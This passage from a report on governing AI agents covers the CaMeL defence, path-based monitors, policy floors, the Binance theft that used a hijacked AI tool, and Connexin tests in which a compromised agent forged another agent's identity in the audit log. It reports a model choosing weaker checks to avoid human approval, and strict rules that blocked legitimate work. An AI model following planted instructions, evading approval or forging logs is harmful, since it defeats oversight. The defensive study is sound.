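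These sets should include permissions to use tools as well as permissions to see data. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide an agent's authority into data access, inference rights, tool rights and action rights, and note that access control traditionally governs only data access.

Several of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey enforce part of the rule with cryptographic tokens whose scope a holder can narrow, but not widen, before passing them on. Somebody still has to choose the right scope at the start, and some of these systems leave that choice to a model. Other systems keep the credentials with an intermediary, which checks each operation against the user's approval and carries it out, so the agent never holds a reusable secret. A delegated agent may also carry on after its delegator has changed the plan. The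 two main industry protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other standardise logins and broad scopes, but leave limits as fine as "this order only" to whoever builds the workflow.

Even perfect intersections leave some room for abuse. The refund agent needs P, so a planted complaint might still lead it to refund 140 euros for a machine that arrived intact. Harm can also come from combining permissions that are each harmless alone, such as reading a private record and writing to a public one. Zhou and Zhang describe monitors that check for forbidden sequences of actions, though a monitor can check only the actions it has access to.

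### Separating the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a defence from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that tackles the problem earlier by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. That model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to fulfil it. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material, such as a complaint, and returns values for the program to use. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may see it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks this information against security policies written in ordinary code.

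To summarize a ticket, the first model would write a program that reads the ticket, gets a summary and saves it. Planted text could distort the summary but could not add a step that opens a different ticket. If the program legitimately handled restricted data, the labels would follow that data, and a suitable policy could keep it out of tickets that outsiders can read.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks that includes planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for.

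For a workflow that pays out money, that tradeoff looks reasonable. But the guarantee covers only what the policies cover, and someone has to write policies for each tool. CaMeL does not stop a false statement in a complaint from producing a false summary. It also works poorly for open-ended jobs such as "deal with whatever this email asks", where the plan depends on text that the planning model must not see. Refunds suit it better because their steps are known in advance, but that also means a shop could get much of the benefit from a fixed orchestrator.

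### The hijacked tool in the Binance theft

An internal AI tool also played a part in the theft of about 6.3 billion dollars from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) recounts the attack using Binance's first incident report. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September, a second engineer interviewed for a fake job and downloaded a coding test containing malware.

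On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer "plus an internal AI tool" to take control of the first engineer's system and another wallet developer's. Nine days later, they used that developer's computer and credentials stolen from the first engineer to run a script that began emptying Binance's internet-connected wallets. The transfers continued for almost four hours. In its *Security Incident Update*, Binance promised to cover all losses from its own funds and an emergency reserve, so customers should not need to sue anyone to recover the stolen money.

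Accounts differ on how important the AI tool was. Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) opens by saying that the hackers used the tool to take control of the wallets, but its timeline shows them using it to reach two developers' systems, more than a week before the theft. In Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026), Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, listed "AI techniques" among the attackers' methods, a term that is too broad to show what the tool did. The headline of Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026) attributes the hack to writing software by prompting an AI. The first engineer was looking for an AI coding tool when he downloaded the tampered installer, but a fake copy of any popular program could have worked as well.

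In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the only new element was the attackers' use of the victim's AI. Segal said the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, didn't require a model. Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has some interest in publicizing fake interviews, but the published timeline supports the argument.

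It is harder to say whether the tool was a confused deputy. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, a blog's reading of the incident report, points out that Binance did not explain how the attackers used the tool. They may have induced it to use access that the second engineer lacked, much as Costello's ticket did with the record editor. Or the tool may have done only what that engineer was entitled to ask of it, in which case the attackers were using a stolen identity. Limiting the tool's authority to what the task required would help in the first case, but in the second it would help only if the engineer had more access than the work required.

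According to Onchain Diary, the first engineer's computer also held a token that could deploy containers (packaged programs), and the attackers used it to get their script to the service that signs Binance's transfers. If using the token to deploy there had required a second person's approval, the attackers would have needed another way in, regardless of what the AI tool had done for them.

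## Two designs that enforce rules outside the model

Least privilege limits what an agent can reach, but the agent can still choose the wrong permitted action. For example, a refund agent may be allowed both to pay a claim immediately and to send it to an employee. Two designs published in 2026 handle such choices by putting fixed rules between the model's proposal and the action. One sets a minimum level of review for each case, and the other considers earlier steps when judging each action.

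### A minimum level of review

In *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026) studied how a contact-centre company sets up accounts for new staff. For each person, a model picks one of three levels of checking: standard, enhanced or human approval. Company policy requires human approval for managers and contractors with high data access. If the model picks a lower level for one of them, the software still creates the account, and the mistake may go unnoticed until an audit.

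In their design, ordinary code calculates the minimum level of review that policy requires, using the person's data access, seniority and employment type from a validated record. The model receives the same record and proposes a level, with a reason. The software applies the stricter of the two, so the model can only add review. If the model's answer is malformed or gives no reason, the software uses a default level from the same policy.

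Let m(e) be the model's proposal for a case e, f(e) the floor and d(e) the default, with the levels ordered from standard up to human approval. The level applied, g(e), is:

g(e) = max(m(e), f(e)) if the model's answer is valid

g(e) = d(e) if it is not, where d(e) ≥ f(e)

The design guarantees that g(e) ≥ f(e) in every case and for any model, however bad its proposals. This is because the larger of two levels is at least as high as either, and the designers set the default at or above the floor.

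The guarantee holds only if the record is accurate, the policy is right, the levels form a fixed order, and nothing can create an account without passing through this step. Pacella and colleagues expressly exclude falsified records, mistakes in extracting data from documents, prompt injection in free text, and misuse of tools later in the workflow. Where several rules apply to one case, the strictest floor applies. Changing the policy requires replacing the function that computes the floor, but no retraining or new prompt.

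In the refund workflow, the levels might be automatic payment, a second automated check and approval by an employee. The floor would be employee approval for any refund above 200 euros, based on the price in the order record. The model could still send a 140-euro complaint to an employee if it flagged the complaint as unusual, but it could not let a 1,400-euro refund skip employee approval. If a customer wrote "your manager has agreed to 900 euros" in a complaint, the floor would not change, because the code that computes it never uses the complaint.

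### What the onboarding test measured

The test used 166 invented staff profiles, which the company supplied and judged realistic. Policy required human approval for 43 of them. Pacella and colleagues ran two small open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, each with about 8 billion parameters, and compared them with the policy code on its own. Accuracy here means correctly deciding whether a profile needs human approval.

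| Configuration | Accuracy | Required approvals missed | Unnecessary approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy code alone | 100% | 0 of 43 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 alone | 74.1% | 43 of 43 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 94.0% | 0 of 43 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 with the floor | 100% | 0 of 43 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 with the floor | 95.2% | 0 of 43 | 8 |

Qwen2.5 put all 43 sensitive profiles at the enhanced level, one step too low. Its accuracy still looked tolerable because the other 123 profiles needed no approval. In one answer it described a supervisor's seniority and data access as risky, then chose enhanced checks, giving the reason that they would avoid a further human approval. Like the PocketOS agent's "confession", this explanation may not match the process behind the choice, but the answer shows that a model can flag a risk and still pick the wrong action.

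Llama 3.1 erred towards caution. The floor can't lower a proposal, so variation between runs probably explains the fall from ten unnecessary approvals to eight.

The perfect record on required approvals with the floor in place was expected, because the same policy supplied both the floor and the correct answers. Pacella and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the models' results without the floor. But the prompt never stated the approval rule, and only advised conservative choices where data access was high. Qwen2.5's failure to guess the company's threshold does not show that it would break a rule it had been given, so the paper's conclusion that prompts are not enough goes beyond its evidence.

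*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) provides better evidence for that conclusion. It tested models that had the full policy in their prompts on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In the airline tasks, an open model with 26 billion parameters broke the policy in 234 of the 353 actions that changed a booking or other record, or 66%. Most violations involved acting without the customer's confirmation. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the rate falls to 37%. When fixed code checked each action against rules drawn from the policy, only 3 of 116 completed actions broke it. These models are modest by late 2026 standards, and stronger ones would probably follow written rules more often.

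The policy code alone made no mistakes, so a company might also ask why it needs a model here. In one run with Qwen2.5, the floor raised 143 of the 166 decisions, 43 of them to human approval. Pacella and colleagues accept that a plain rule would do for this decision and describe it as a stress test. They think the model is useful for choices that policy leaves open, such as the new employee's role profile. That is plausible, but they did not measure whether the model made those choices well.

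The log records the model's proposal, any correction and the level applied, which would matter in a negligence claim. If a company's log showed 143 corrections in 166 cases and the company later switched the floor off, it would struggle to argue that a missed approval was unforeseeable.

### Rules about sequences

The floor applies to one decision at a time, but some rules depend on the order of events. For example, a bank might allow its agent to read a confidential merger file and to email clients, but forbid it to email a client after reading the file. This rule is an information barrier, which keeps people who hold confidential information apart from those who could misuse it.

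*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that no check on single actions can enforce such a rule. Suppose that in one run the agent emails a client to suggest waiting until Friday before buying shares, and in another it reads the merger file and then sends the same email. A check that receives only the proposed email has the same input both times, so it must give the same answer. It will therefore either permit the breach or block the harmless email as well. A more sophisticated filter would not help, because its input would still not show whether the agent had read the merger file.

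Kaptein and colleagues define a path as the sequence of steps an agent has taken, each with a type, an input and an output. A step may be a model call, a call to a tool or a delegation to another agent. A policy is a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is the path so far, s* is the proposed next step, and Σ is a record shared across all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the step would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can recompute any decision. For the bank's rule, the result can only be 0 or 1.

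| Path so far | Proposed step | Check on single actions | Path policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Read the file | Allow | 0 |
| Empty | Email the client | Allow | 0 |
| Email the client | Read the file | Allow | 0 |
| Read the file | Email the client | Allow | 1 |

Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the path P and the shared record Σ. An instruction in a prompt is not a policy in this sense because it can't block a step. The shared record matters when the agent that read the file asks a second agent to send the email. The second agent's own path doesn't include reading the file, so only Σ can connect the two steps. Kaptein and colleagues leave open exactly what an agent should inherit from the agents it delegates to, but they think it must inherit the highest sensitivity level and any barrier tags.

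For the bank's rule, the software can store one flag recording whether the agent has read the file, instead of searching the whole path each time. The flag is cruder than the labels in CaMeL, which follow individual pieces of data, because it would block every later client email, even one unrelated to the file.

When several policies apply, the design combines them into one violation score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

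If three policies each return 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. An organisation that blocks anything above 0.4 would then stop the action, even though each policy scored it at only 0.2. The formula gives the true chance of at least one violation only if the policies' risks are independent. If two policies react to the same feature of an email, the formula counts that feature twice.

The organisation sets thresholds for letting a step through, pausing it for a hint or human approval, or blocking it. The stated aim is to maximise useful work while keeping expected violations within a budget.

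The two runs above practically prove the need for some memory of earlier steps. The rest of the framework is supported only by argument, as the paper reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, which sells software built on these ideas. Kyvvu's scores are currently severity ratings that nobody has checked against real violation rates, so a risk officer could not yet read the budget as an expected number of breaches.

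*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another monitor of this kind, which can block an email because of the steps that led to it. Yu and colleagues report that it raised the pass rate on six hand-picked customer-service tasks from 58% to 98%. The sample is small, but the result shows that such policies can run in practice.

### A limit on many small refunds

The shop's 200-euro rule applies to each refund separately, so a customer could claim 140 euros three times and collect 420 euros without an employee reviewing any of the refunds. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, call this a cumulative sum violation. In their example, a purchasing agent may spend up to 100 dollars on one purchase and 250 dollars in a day. It makes three purchases of 90 dollars, each within the first limit, but the total of 270 dollars exceeds the daily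 limit.

Each complaint starts a new run with an empty path, so the shop has to keep the customer's total in the shared record. Let T be the amount refunded to a customer in the past 30 days and a the refund now proposed. The rule is:

if T + a > 200, an employee must approve

| Refund proposed | T before | T + a | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 euros | 0 | 140 | Automatic payment |
| 50 euros | 140 | 190 | Automatic payment |
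| 40 euros | 190 | 230 | Employee approval |

The two designs work well together here because the shared record supplies the total that sets the floor, and nothing the model proposes can override that floor. The rule also limits the loss if a planted complaint persuades the model to pay for undamaged goods.

The limit can fail if two complaints for 140 euros arrive together, because both runs may read a total of zero and pay. Kyvvu's shared record has this weakness because its copies can briefly differ, and Kaptein and colleagues concede that it may miss violations when many agents run at once. As with delegated purchases, the remedy is to reserve the amount in the shared record before paying.

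*Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' actions, counts a payment attempt against the quota even when nobody knows whether it succeeded. This is safe, but after a 140-euro payment times out, a retry would go to an employee. A customer with three accounts would also have three separate totals, and Kurady and colleagues point out that better records can't correct a total added up for the wrong person. Matching accounts by payment card would help, but it could merge two members of one household.

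Caps also block a lot of activity. In tests of agents that pay for online services, *APEX* (2026) found that a spending policy cut total spending by 27.3%. The policy blocked requests that were over budget, so only 52.8% of requests succeeded. This shows that the policy limited spending, but not that the blocked requests were wasteful. The shop can send claims above the limit to an employee instead of refusing them, since an honest customer may well have bought two broken machines.

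### GraphFlow's reviewed workflows

Both designs check the actions a model proposes, but GraphFlow lets the model propose less. In *GraphFlow*, Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026) describe a system from their healthcare software company, MedFlow, in which people review workflow diagrams and ordinary software runs them. A model may find a suitable diagram, draft a new one or suggest a limited edit, fill in the inputs, and launch or schedule the workflow. Once the workflow is running, the model affects what comes next only where the diagram includes a model step.

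If the shop used GraphFlow, a model could match a complaint to the approved "damaged goods" workflow and enter the order number. Once the workflow started, the model could not look up another customer or pay before the check. Planted text might still cause it to pick the wrong workflow or give a wrong answer at a model step.

For diagrams without loops or parallel branches, GraphFlow adds contracts. Each step declares what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. For every arrow from a step u to a step v, a checker must confirm that:

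Ensures(u) ⇒ Requires(v)

The payment step might require an amount of at most 200 euros. In the original refund workflow, the rules engine runs before the model proposes an amount, so it cannot check that amount. A contract check should reveal this gap and lead the designer to move the rule after the proposal. The designer could instead declare an assumption that the model never proposes more than 200 euros. The diagram would then pass the contract check, and only a check during the run would catch a larger amount.

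Morris and colleagues state two theorems. The first is that a workflow that finishes will end in the promised state if its starting conditions hold, every action satisfies its contract and the checker has accepted the proofs. It doesn't show that the workflow will finish, or that the promised state is the one the clinic wanted. Model answers, human decisions and outside systems count as assumptions, which the log records. The second theorem is that replaying a run from its log gives the same result, provided the log holds every uncertain outcome that affected the route.

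The proof checker was still in development when the paper appeared in January 2026. An earlier prototype without it ran for a year at three clinics, where 97.08% of 8,728 runs completed. Most of the 255 failures came from missing permissions or faulty patient records. But a run counted as complete if a single call to create an order in the health record system succeeded. The pilot therefore measured how reliable that connection was. It did not test the contracts or the claim that reviewed diagrams work better than a model's improvised plans.

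### Fixed order or model's choice

Part of the case for a fixed order is theoretical. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that a model asked what to do next draws the next step from a probability distribution, which can't guarantee correct loops, branches or endings. It is right that there is no guarantee, but experiments are needed to show how often models actually go wrong.

In *STAGE*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this at BMO, a Canadian bank. They turned written procedures into reviewed graphs and ran each graph in two ways, changing only whether code or the model chose the next step. The figures below are the share of cases that succeeded in all three attempts.

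| Workflow and model | Code chooses | Model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom support, GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.5% | 45.0% |
| Telecom support, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 20.0% |
| Bank disputes, GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| Bank disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.0% | 34.0% |

The gap is large, but the test put the models at a disadvantage. They could jump to any step in the graph, including steps the procedure did not allow next, and the bank had chosen them partly for their low cost. Another comparison suggests that short instructions matter as much as a fixed order. When Luo and colleagues kept the order fixed but gave every step the whole policy instead of the relevant part, the success rate fell by 22.5 to 74 percentage points.

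*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It compared putting the whole procedure in the prompt with using LangGraph, a framework for coding an agent's steps. With a Claude Sonnet model as judge, the prompt won all 15 quality comparisons across three domains. With GPT-4.1 as judge, it won 11, and LangGraph won none.

Luo and colleagues checked whether cases repeatedly ended correctly on inexpensive models, while the prompting study had models grade the work of more capable ones. For refunds, Luo and colleagues' measure is closer to what matters, because a pleasant conversation that ends in a wrong payment is still a failure. Stronger models may well narrow the gap, but a high average would not limit the size of the worst refund, so the payment limit should stay in code regardless of how the steps are chosen.

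An organisation can also move from one arrangement to the other. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) proposes letting agents explore a new kind of task and then extracting fixed workflows from the logs of successful runs. The refund workflow fits the paper's middle category, in which the steps are fixed and a model only interprets or classifies. The paper estimates that such a workflow uses 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 to 50,000 when agents run the process. The model could still sensibly be left to choose which records to read when a complaint makes no sense, as long as payment remains a fixed step governed by a fixed rule.

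### Missing rules, bad inputs and blocked work

These designs enforce only the rules that somebody wrote. *Agenra*'s monitor has a mathematically proved core, but according to its documentation, it can't enforce a requirement missing from the policy. In the retail tasks of Yu and colleagues, fixed rules cut violations from 30.8% to 6.9% of the actions that changed records. Of the 40 remaining violations, 21 fell under two clauses that the rules had left out, one of which limited where a refund could go. A shop that enforced a 200-euro limit perfectly but had no rule on destination could still send every refund to a stranger's card. Morris and colleagues concede that a badly specified workflow can pass verification and still be wrong, and they leave human reviewers to catch this. Luo and colleagues add that a faulty graph repeats its mistake in every case.

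A sound rule can also fail when its input is wrong. Suppose the shop requires an employee's approval for "high-risk" complaints and lets the model assign the risk label. If the model labels a fraudulent claim low-risk, the floor drops to automatic payment and the shop pays the claim, even though the formal guarantee still holds. Pacella and colleagues avoid this by computing the floor from validated fields alone. This works where the relevant facts exist as fields, but whether a photograph shows real damage does not.

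The influence can be harder to spot when it builds up over several steps. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that must escalate any application with three or more material exceptions. The first step finds four. Later steps resolve one as an address mismatch, remove one as a duplicate and dismiss one as too small to matter. The final rule counts one exception and lets the application through, though no component had authority to decide that. They recommend recounting from the original documents, which requires the workflow to keep anything it would otherwise discard. They admit that if a second model has to judge what is "material", it may judge the same way as the first. They offer worked examples but no experiment, and most of the researchers work at RunCtrl, whose name suggests an interest in selling such controls.

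Strict rules do not always reduce the useful work an agent completes. In the airline tasks, the share of runs that finished correctly without a violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6% under the fixed rules, partly because the agent could try something else after an action was refused. But Yu and colleagues also found that a model can easily make mistakes when it drafts rules from a policy document. One draft required the customer to log in before the agent used any tool, including the tools that log customers in, so no conversation could have started. Structural checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. Some errors remained, such as a rule that blocked permitted cabin upgrades.

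The trade-off was sharpest in AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks. One correction to the rules cut successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57% to 14%, because the stricter rule refused recipients the user had not named. Legitimate work often involves finding a name or account number in a document, and an attacker would plant a false one in the same place.

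Pacella and colleagues accept that their floor does not limit excessive caution, and they suggest adding upper limits and monitoring reviewers' workload. If the policy software fails, Kaptein and colleagues would rather stop all agents than let them run unchecked, so the agents' availability depends on that software's reliability.

Kaptein and colleagues advise testing a new rule before enforcing it, in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. Yu and colleagues did something similar by replaying old transcripts. In a telecom test, a model had turned "check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a ban on requests for overdue bills. The replay showed that this rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. A shop could likewise run its 30-day limit against last year's refunds and count how many honest customers it would have kept waiting.

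## A clinical research pipeline whose audit log named the wrong agent

A shop that replays last year's refunds to test a new rule needs an accurate audit trail. In *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* (November 2026), Alzahrani and Alaskar attacked Connexin, a multi-agent system they had built, and found that it logged forged messages under the name of an agent that had not sent them.

Connexin is meant for clinical research groups, which might have one agent define which patients to study, another check doses and a third review the result. Each agent may handle patient records, so the group needs to keep every agent to its role and to know afterwards which agent produced each output.

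### One relay between the agents

Every part of Connexin runs in its own container. Outside callers can reach only the gateway, which checks their tokens. The two agents in the test, a worker and a reviewer, each sit on a private network shared only with a relay, which carries all messages between the components. The relay checks each message against a registry of the receivers and message types each agent may use. It puts permitted messages in the receiver's mailbox, rejects the others and writes every decision to a ledger. Agents check their mailboxes every half second and acknowledge each message after processing it.

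Connexin had passed its own tests of whether it worked as designed. Alzahrani and Alaskar then assumed that an attacker had taken full control of the worker, perhaps through prompt injection, and could send any request from inside its container. The attacker had only the worker's access, plus, for one attack, the identifiers of messages waiting for another component. The researchers also assumed that the relay and the host computer were sound, and they did not try to break out of a container.

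### Twelve attacks

The two researchers derived four requirements from guidance on clinical governance, turned them into twelve attacks and ran each attack 100 times. The table shows how many attempts succeeded.

| Requirement | What the compromised worker tried | Original | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment: agents act only within their roles | Connect directly to the reviewer or the gateway; use a forbidden route or message type; write to an agent that does not exist | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
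| Attribution: each action traces to the agent that took it | Pose as the reviewer; replay an old request; send a message without credentials | 200 of 200 | 0 of 300 |
| Non-interference: agents cannot read or alter each other's work | Read the gateway's mailbox; acknowledge the gateway's messages | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Protected oversight: agents cannot read audit data or send data out directly | Read the ledger; connect to the internet | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

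The original system did not use agent credentials, so the attribution attack in which an agent omits its credentials did not apply to it. It blocked all 500 attempts to bypass its routing rules but none of the other 600 attacks.

When the worker posed as the reviewer, the ledger attributed all 100 messages to the reviewer. When the worker acknowledged the gateway's messages, which meant the gateway would never process them, the ledger showed 100 ordinary acknowledgements with no record of who had made them. Reading the gateway's mailbox left no entry in the ledger.

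An investigator using this ledger would have looked for a fault in the reviewer's model, prompt or data. Alzahrani and Alaskar call a trusted but wrong log arguably worse than a missing one. That seems right, because an investigator with no log at least knows to look for other evidence.

### Why identity must come from credentials

The original relay identified a sender by the name in the message, and the worker put the reviewer's name in its own message. The registry allowed the reviewer to write to the gateway, so the relay accepted the message and copied the false name into the ledger. The routing check applied its rule correctly to a false input. A minimum level of review can fail in the same way when it depends on a risk label chosen by the model.

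Whoever writes a message controls everything in it, so a name in the message doesn't prove who sent it. A token is better evidence because the sender has to possess it. In the hardened version, each agent has its own random token, and only the relay holds the list that matches tokens to agents. If the worker claims to be the reviewer, the relay finds that the token belongs to the worker, refuses the message and logs both the real and claimed identities.

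The hardened relay also rejects repeated requests and any request outside a 30-second window. Only a mailbox's owner can read or acknowledge its messages, only the operator can read the ledger, and the containers have no route to the internet. The changes to the relay took about 80 lines of code.

The hardening measures added very little delay. For a one-kilobyte message, the original relay added a median of 0.29 milliseconds compared with a direct connection, and the hardened relay added 0.53. With 16 senders at once, hardening cut the relay's throughput by 8%. Far more delay came from Connexin checking mailboxes only every half second, which made the median delivery take about 265 milliseconds.

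The experiment used two agents on one host, with invented messages, scripted attacks and no language model. It therefore shows what a hijacked agent could do, but not how often a prompt injection would make a model do it. Because fixed code handled scripted requests, the 100 repetitions mainly confirm that each result was stable. Alzahrani and Alaskar also designed the hardened version around the weaknesses they had found, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle attacks they did not think of.

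But the original flaw also exists outside Connexin. Alzahrani and Alaskar cite a security analysis of Agent2Agent, a widely used protocol for communication between agents. The analysis found that the protocol establishes identity for a connection but does not carry that identity along a chain of delegation.

Anyone who steals a token can act under its owner's name, and the log will again name the wrong agent. Alzahrani and Alaskar recommend signed messages or mutual authentication where an attacker might read the relay's traffic or memory. Tokens also don't stop a hijacked agent from putting false or confidential data into messages it is allowed to send.

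An audit log can name the right agent and still omit the main fact, which is where the agent's instruction came from. In the ServiceNow test, an accurate log could have shown that the record-editing agent acted with the administrator's rights, but not that the instruction came from a stranger's ticket.

### What a log entry should contain

Darapaneni and colleagues deal with this by recording where each instruction came from. In their example, a public office uses a chain of agents to handle citizens' grievances, and an attachment contains an instruction to refund 5,000 rupees. One agent asks for the next agent to be given the right to make payments. It does not hold that right itself, so the handoff grants only the right to update the case. The log entry lists both the requested and granted rights and identifies the instruction's source as retrieved content. An investigator can therefore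 see that content the agents read led one of them to request a right it couldn't pass on.

The same approach works for the refund. Suppose the customer with the cracked 140-euro coffee machine writes that a manager has agreed to 900 euros, and the model proposes that amount. The payment application refuses, and the case goes to an employee, who approves 140 euros. The record might look like this:

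| Field | Entry for this refund | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated identity | Payment application | Its token |
| Delegating party | Orchestrator, acting for the customer-service team | The orchestrator's token and the case record |
| Permission used | Pay up to 200 euros to the card used for this order | Payment account settings |
| Input | Complaint, which is the source of the 900-euro figure; order record showing a price of 140 euros | Stored copies of both |
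| Rule and model versions | Refund limit, version 7; model name, version and prompt version | Orchestrator |
| Proposed action | Refund 900 euros | Model's output, copied unchanged |
| Refusal | 900 euros refused at 10:02 as above the limit | Payment application |
| Approval | Named employee approved 140 euros at 10:41 | Employee's login |
| Executed action | 140 euros paid at 10:42, with payment identifier | Payment service's confirmation |

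If the shop recorded only the payment, this refund would look routine and the log would not show the attempt to get 900 euros. Repeated refusals are often the first sign that somebody is testing the limits. The third column matters because the model should not be the source of any entry except its own proposal. A model's "refund completed" message may be wrong, but the payment service's confirmation can be checked against a bank statement.

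Connexin's relay both enforces the rules and writes the ledger, so an attacker who controlled the relay could falsify everything. The shop could reduce this risk by sending each entry to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. The stored complaints also contain names and addresses, so the shop should restrict who can read them.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

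Even an accurate log may not show why a refund went wrong. A conventional program often stops with an error where it fails, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can fail silently, and an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later.

Researchers call the search for the responsible agent and step "failure attribution". Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the main benchmark, Who&When. It contains logs of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer research questions. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The action is a decisive error if:

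Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

The correct answer in the benchmark is the earliest such error. If a misread order number leads to a wrong refund, the shop will probably notice the payment first, but the decisive error is the misreading. Finding such errors is hard for people too. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

In 2025, the best method for identifying the responsible agent named the right one in 53.5% of cases. A different method was best at finding the exact step, but it scored only 14.2%. Methods published since then trace how information passes from one step to the next. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works backwards from the wrong result, picks up to four suspect steps and has a model judge whether correcting each one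 would have prevented the failure.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used which earlier results. In one failure, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent overlooked an entry in it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. *DeFA* correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses handoffs and repeated text to select steps for a model to examine closely.

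| Study | Model that read the logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, October 2026 | GPT-4o | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |

The scores are only roughly comparable, partly because some studies gave the model the correct answer to the original task and others didn't. The second row combines separate results for the benchmark's two parts, weighted by size. The improvement is still large, and much of it seems to come from better methods, since Liao and colleagues used the same model family as the 2025 study. When Deng and colleagues simply gave three newer models the whole log, they found the right step in only 15% to 18% of cases.

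Longer logs remain difficult. On a benchmark of runs averaging 156 steps, Luo, Ling and Fang at best found the exact step in 23.6% of cases and came within five steps of it in 36.2%. They used inexpensive models for that test, so stronger ones might do better.

Much higher scores have been reported, but they need careful interpretation. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting an error into a successful run, so the right answer is known. On 300 of its text cases, Deng and colleagues found the exact step 80.3% of the time. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, showed that the inserted errors can leave telltale signs, which real failures are unlikely to contain. In two of the benchmark's systems, a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step's reasoning in isolation picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs.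 In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

### More complete logs, and more than one answer

The Who&When logs record each agent's outputs but omit much of its input. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers could not reliably explain at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from logs like these. They collected 220 new failures with full records, including each step's inputs, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design. Using only the outputs, their method identified the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. Using the full records, it identified the right agent in 65.9% and the right step in 30.3%. Rerunning the system from suspect steps raised the step accuracy to 33.3%.

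These results are a good reason to log inputs as well as actions, but even with the full record, the method missed the step in more than two-thirds of cases. Some of those failures may not have a single correct answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they considered faulty in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% by just one. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked and received no guidance on what counted as the right strategy, so they may have agreed more often about the most serious error. Still, the result suggests that a tool should give investigators several candidate steps with reasons, as the paper recommends.

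Which step is blamed also depends on how a cause is defined. Suppose a model misreads a price of 1,400 euros as 140, and an employee who is supposed to compare it with the order record approves the refund without checking. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the misreading is the decisive error because it came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the employee's step, because the mistake could still be corrected until the employee, who was responsible for catching it, failed to do so.

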